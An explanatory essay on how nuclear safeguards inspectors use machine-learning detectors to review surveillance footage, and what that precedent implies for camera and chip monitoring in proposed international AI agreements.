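Inspectors compare the footage with what the operator has declared. If the operator declared 12 transfers in six months and the cameras show 13 casks leaving the pond, the operator has to explain the extra one. Inspectors also need to know whether each cask arrived, which can require following it through pictures from several cameras.

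The IAEA installs cameras in storage areas, in and near spent fuel ponds, and at the other points nuclear material can pass through. The cameras take a still picture every one second to ten minutes or more. Enrichment plants need frequent pictures, but longer intervals are enough in a storage hall, where moving the material requires a crane.

A camera that takes one picture every five minutes takes about 105,000 a year. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), so at that rate it would have collected about 147 million pictures. Inspectors have to find the very few that show anything relevant. At some facilities, reviewing one month of footage took several person-days in 2021. If it took three, an inspector working 20 days a month could keep up with about seven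 such facilities by doing nothing else.

### From motion detection to trained detectors

The traditional aid is change detection. An inspector marks an area of interest in the camera's picture, such as the surface of the pond, and a program flags images in which that area has changed. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* calls this effective for regular processes. But the program cannot tell a cask from a shadow or a cleaner, and it ignores everything outside the marked area. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, built a prototype called VideoZoom that detects changes across the whole picture. There are too many changes to view one by one, so VideoZoom summarises them in layers, and the reviewer zooms in on whatever looks relevant.

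Inspectors used the same review program, GARS, for more than two decades. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021) describe its replacement in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*. The new software plays footage from several cameras in sync, detects motion better and produces more informative reports. IAEA inspectors who tried it expected it to save them a lot of time. None of these features required machine learning, but the developers designed NGSR so that they could add it later.

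A trained detector flags particular objects rather than any change. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021) report a first trial in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. They labelled casks by hand in 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five facilities, then trained the YOLOv3 object-detection network on about 1,900 of the images and tested it on 475 others, chosen at random. It reached a mean average precision of 92.9%.

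The 92.9% figure is the detector's average precision, not the share of casks it found. The detector gives each possible cask a confidence score and flags those that score above a threshold set by the user. A lower threshold finds more casks but causes more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the results at every threshold into one number. The share of casks that an inspector would miss depends on the threshold she chooses.

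A detector's miss rate per image also differs from its miss rate per event. Suppose a detector misses a cask in 10% of images, and each cask is in view for five images. If the misses were independent, the detector would overlook the whole movement once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). But if it fails because a lamp above the pond is broken, it will probably fail on all five images, and it could miss close to one movement in ten.

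A detector that scores well on random test images may do worse once inspectors start using it. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reports on a panel of researchers from US national laboratories who discussed why. The events that matter are so rare that a random sample may contain hardly any. Developers who keep testing on the same data gradually fit their model to it. Conditions also change after deployment, for instance when a plant starts using a new type of cask.

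A model can be misleading even when it appears to focus on the right features. The panel discussed a model that appeared to focus on the vertical stripes experts expected in spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time. Closer analysis showed that it had classified the spectrograms as curtains.

The IAEA's team next worked on fitting detectors into the inspectors' routine. In *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (2021), Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues proposed running the models on footage as it arrived at headquarters, so that inspectors would not have to wait for results. They also had some success with a network that used short clips to recognise when a cask entered or left a pool.

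By 2024 the system ran automatically on dedicated servers. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) applied it to CANDU reactors, a Canadian design whose frequent cask movements create especially heavy review work. They found it far more accurate than motion detection. The review software marks the events the system finds and can fill in a draft report, leaving the inspector to interpret the events.

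A detector trained on casks may miss a diversion that uses some other container. One possible remedy is a network that learns what normally happens in front of a camera. The network predicts the next few images, and a program flags the real ones if they differ too much from the prediction. Thomas and colleagues tried this in 2021 and called the early results promising. The method needs no labelled examples of diversion, but an unusual repair could trigger a flag as easily as a diversion could.

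### One small model for each camera

Nuclear plants differ too much for one detector to suit them all. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that each task needs its own model or at least its own fine-tuning. Inspectors don't have time to label a large set of images for every task, and the footage is too sensitive to send to an outside company.

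The Next Generation Model Trainer, which Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, describe, reduces the labelling so that inspectors can do it themselves. In outline, they would train a model like this:

1. The inspector chooses a camera, an area of interest and an activity, such as a cask entering the pond.
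2. A large vision model, already trained on other images, turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content.
3. The inspector labels a few pictures as relevant or irrelevant, and a small classifier learns to tell them apart from those numbers.
4. The program asks the inspector to label the pictures that would improve the classifier most, typically those it is least sure about (active learning).
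5. It copies each label to very similar pictures (label propagation).
6. Inspectors test the classifier on more footage before they rely on it.

The small classifier explains why a few labels can be enough. In its simplest form, it would calculate the probability that a picture is relevant as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *x* is the list of numbers from the vision model, and training only has to find the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the list has 1,000 numbers, training has to learn 1,001 values, while the many millions in the vision model stay fixed. Label propagation adds training examples without requiring the inspector to label more pictures. If she labels 50 pictures and the program copies each label to 40 similar ones, the classifier gains about 2,000 examples. But if she labels one picture wrongly, the program would copy the error to 40 others.

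Active learning can also miss new kinds of events. The program selects pictures near the boundary between relevant and irrelevant for a reviewer to label, but a classifier can be confidently wrong about something absent from its training footage. If nobody has ever removed fuel through a particular door, the program may never select pictures of the first removal.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are trying to avoid separate training altogether. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes et al., 2026) uses models that link images with text, so a reviewer can type a description of what she wants to find. At a training exercise, the software processed the pictures overnight, and participants liked the text prompts when they saw the results on the last day. Their approval is weak evidence of accuracy, but the approach could help reviewers find objects that nobody thought to include in a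 classifier.

Going from the 2021 cask detector to routine use by Euratom inspectors took about five years. The models' limitations can explain only part of that time, since the 2021 detector already worked fairly well on ordinary test images. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes the initial training as quick and the testing and validation with inspectors as lengthy. The developers also had to follow strict data-security rules. Alignment researchers who use public models and benchmarks can skip much of this.

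### What it means to reduce 700 events to 11

In one example from the Joint Research Centre, the new tool reduced the number of events needing manual review over six months from 700 to 11, a cut of 98%. Euratom is now introducing the tool at installations across the EU. The example doesn't include the number of cameras or sites that produced the 700 events, so other sites may see a larger or smaller reduction.

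The tool probably saves less than 98% of review time, because false alarms are quick to dismiss. Suppose, as an invented example, that an inspector spends 30 seconds on each of the 689 events that the tool removes and 15 minutes on each of the 11 that remain. The tool then cuts her review from about 8.5 hours to 2.75, making it about three times as fast. If such reviews take up 30% of her working time, and the rest goes to visits, measurements and reports, she does her whole job only about 1.25 times as fast. Finding the real saving would require measuring inspectors' hours as well as counting events.

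The number of relevant events the tool misses matters more. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues tested the tool in a validation campaign at the inspectorates. The Joint Research Centre claims that it still spots "everything that matters", but gives no miss rate or number of relevant events to support this. Even a perfect result on the example would prove little, because confirming an error rate below 1% would take about 300 correct results in a row, as with the classification of exports. That would require about 27 such records, even if all 11 remaining events in each were relevant. Nearly all of those events would be ordinary transfers, which may look quite different from a diversion that somebody has tried to hide.

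Inspectors could look for misses by reviewing a random sample of the events the tool discards. A 5% sample would add about 34 events to the 11, so inspectors would review about 45 of the original 700. If the tool missed 20 separate diversions, the sample would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of them. A single missed diversion would have only a 5% chance of being included, though seals on containers and measurements of the material could still reveal it.

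A tool that misses some events may still do better than a tired person. Suppose an unaided inspector notices 90% of relevant events. If a tool flags 95% of them and she recognises 99% of those, the two together find 94%. If the tool flags only 85%, they find 84%, and the inspectorate saves time but misses more events than it would without the tool. Researchers could test which case applies by inserting known events into old footage and having inspectors review it with and without the tool. They would also have to measure whether inspectors who use the tool become less careful with footage it has not flagged.

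### Why people still draw the conclusions

Thirty outside experts discussed these questions with IAEA staff at a workshop in January 2025. According to the IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". A ban on recommendations is stricter than a ban on automated decisions, because people could still reject a recommendation. The summary gives no reason for the limit, and a disclaimer attributes its views to the participants, so the limit is weaker than a formal rule.

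Accuracy is one possible reason for the limit. The summary lists invented answers, biased training data and models whose decisions nobody can fully explain as risks. Rafael Grossi, who leads the IAEA, said in December 2025 that AI "still needs a human to make sure it is right", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*. These concerns apply more to a chatbot that drafts an assessment than to a classifier that detects casks. If accuracy were the only problem, the agency could relax the limit as models improved.

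Judging by the summary, law explains less. The summary cites no clause that forbids using AI for recommendations, and it quotes the agency's mandate to "take full account of technological developments", which favors using AI. But it also states that AI should stay in line with the safeguards agreements and that people should keep control of findings and conclusions.

A safeguards conclusion also covers much more than footage can show. WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received the IAEA's "broader conclusion" for the fourth consecutive year. This conclusion means that all declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use and that the agency found no indication of undeclared material or activities. Cameras in declared plants can support the first finding, but they reveal almost nothing about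 a secret plant elsewhere. Inspectors have to combine the footage with satellite images, samples, trade information and visits, and decide how much weight to give the absence of suspicious signs.

An adverse finding can have serious consequences. In the 1990s, the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, which led the country to withdraw from its treaty and resulted in sanctions, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). A government accused in this way will want to question the evidence and the people who assessed it, and other governments have to believe the answers. I think this need for trust explains the ban on recommendations better than accuracy or law does. The need would remain even if a model made fewer mistakes than inspectors, although a long public record of correct results might eventually weaken it.

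In practice, the limit still leaves much of the review to software. An inspector who reviews 11 events alone decides what to conclude from them, but the software has already screened out the other 689 as irrelevant. She can still check those, though the tool saves time only because she usually doesn't. Human control of the final conclusion therefore depends on how well people have tested the filter.

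The IAEA's safeguards symposium in November 2026 was an obvious place to present such tests, since its *Scientific Programme* listed both the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools among its topics. No new miss rates for footage review appear to have emerged in the first week after the symposium closed.

### The proposals for AI agreements

People who want international limits on AI development often use the IAEA as a model. Governments might agree, for example, to ban training runs above a certain size and let inspectors check their data centres. Several proposals from 2025 describe how this could work, with machines doing much of the continuous monitoring.

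*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests installing cameras inside data centres to detect whether anyone removes, adds or alters chips. Data centres already have security cameras, but international inspectors would probably install their own. Both sides would also watch the entrances through which chips pass, a method with a precedent in the START treaty on nuclear weapons. The paper rates this kind of joint monitoring as highly feasible within two years.

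In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), cameras also protect other monitoring equipment against tampering. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its building plans, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms full of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies more on chips that would report their own activity through tamper-resistant hardware. Satellites and data on energy use could help find undeclared clusters, and people would carry out physical audits.

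An inspector could concentrate on whether the monitoring still works. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks and checking whether anybody has tampered with their remote monitoring. If someone had tampered with 1% of the servers in a data centre, checking 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A small team could do this in a few days if each check took several minutes, though checks that involved opening the hardware would take longer.

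The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. It would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. If the available methods could not give enough assurance that chips were complying, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved equipment would continuously verify that they stayed off.

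Based on these proposals, the following division of labour seems plausible. I added the software for interpreting footage and sensor data by extending what Euratom already does.

| Task | What machines could do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching chips in a declared data centre | Record footage and flag anyone who opens or moves a server | Compare flagged events with repair records and question the owner |
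| Watching the entrances | Count and identify deliveries | Open suspicious containers |
| Checking what chips compute | Log activity and measure power, heat and network traffic | Inspect random racks for tampering |
| Keeping chips switched off | Raise an alarm at any significant use of power | Investigate alarms and visit the site |
| Finding undeclared clusters | Search satellite images and energy data | Decide which sites to visit, and obtain access |

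### Where the nuclear precedent helps and where it fails

Data centres, like nuclear plants, are large and stay in one place, and their owners can declare them. A standing inspectorate could learn from many sites and improve its tools, as the IAEA and Euratom have done. A store of switched-off chips is the closest match to a nuclear storage hall, because almost nothing should happen there for months and any exception is easy to define.

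A working data centre is much busier. Suppose it has 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers, and one server in 20 needs a repair each year. Technicians would then open about 12 servers a week for legitimate repairs. A classifier might recognise every repair and still be unable to tell whether the technician replaced a broken fan or disabled a monitoring device. AI could compare the footage with the repair log, but a false entry would make an illicit change look routine.

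Chips are also far easier to move than casks. Taking a picture every ten minutes works in a storage hall because moving the material requires a crane. If a technician needs four minutes to remove a server, a camera on that schedule has only a 40% chance of catching her. One picture a second would catch her, but it would produce 600 times as many images. If each camera could cover 50 servers, this data centre would need 250 cameras, and six like it would need more than the IAEA maintains worldwide. Watching the entrances would take far fewer cameras, but it would be enough only if nobody could tamper with the chips while they were still inside.

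The most serious difference is that a violation may involve no visible movement. The same servers can run a permitted service one day and a prohibited training run the next, and better image recognition won't help to tell these apart because footage doesn't show what the servers are computing. Power and network data can help, though they may be unreliable, as the section on training compute described. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that estimates from power use become difficult when a data centre mixes old and new chips.

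The lack of old footage is probably a smaller problem than it seems. The Model Trainer can start with limited data from a new camera, and inspectors could stage violations in a data centre by having someone remove a server in view of the camera. Racks in different data centres look more alike than nuclear plants do, so a classifier trained in one data centre might need little adjustment in another. Staged violations would be less carefully disguised than real ones, but they would let the developers measure how many events the classifier misses from the beginning.

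Access is harder to obtain. Nuclear inspectors can install cameras because governments have signed agreements that let them in, and the inspectors can trust the pictures because the cameras reveal tampering. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts this history and still favours trial inspections. Governments accept close supervision at home, as when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Letting a rival country's inspectors into a data centre that holds valuable models and military work would be a much larger concession.

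AI could reduce that concession if software analysed the footage on site and released only a list of suspicious events. The inspectors would then need assurance that the owner had not altered the software, and the owner would need assurance that the list revealed no secrets. AI could help engineers work on both problems, but governments would still have to agree on the design and on what happens when an inspector wants to see the original footage.

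Cameras would capture even less of the relevant activity if an agreement also restricted AI research. A researcher can work out a more efficient training method on an ordinary laptop, and no camera in a data centre would record it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could restrain advanced AI, has a paper on ways to verify restrictions on research.
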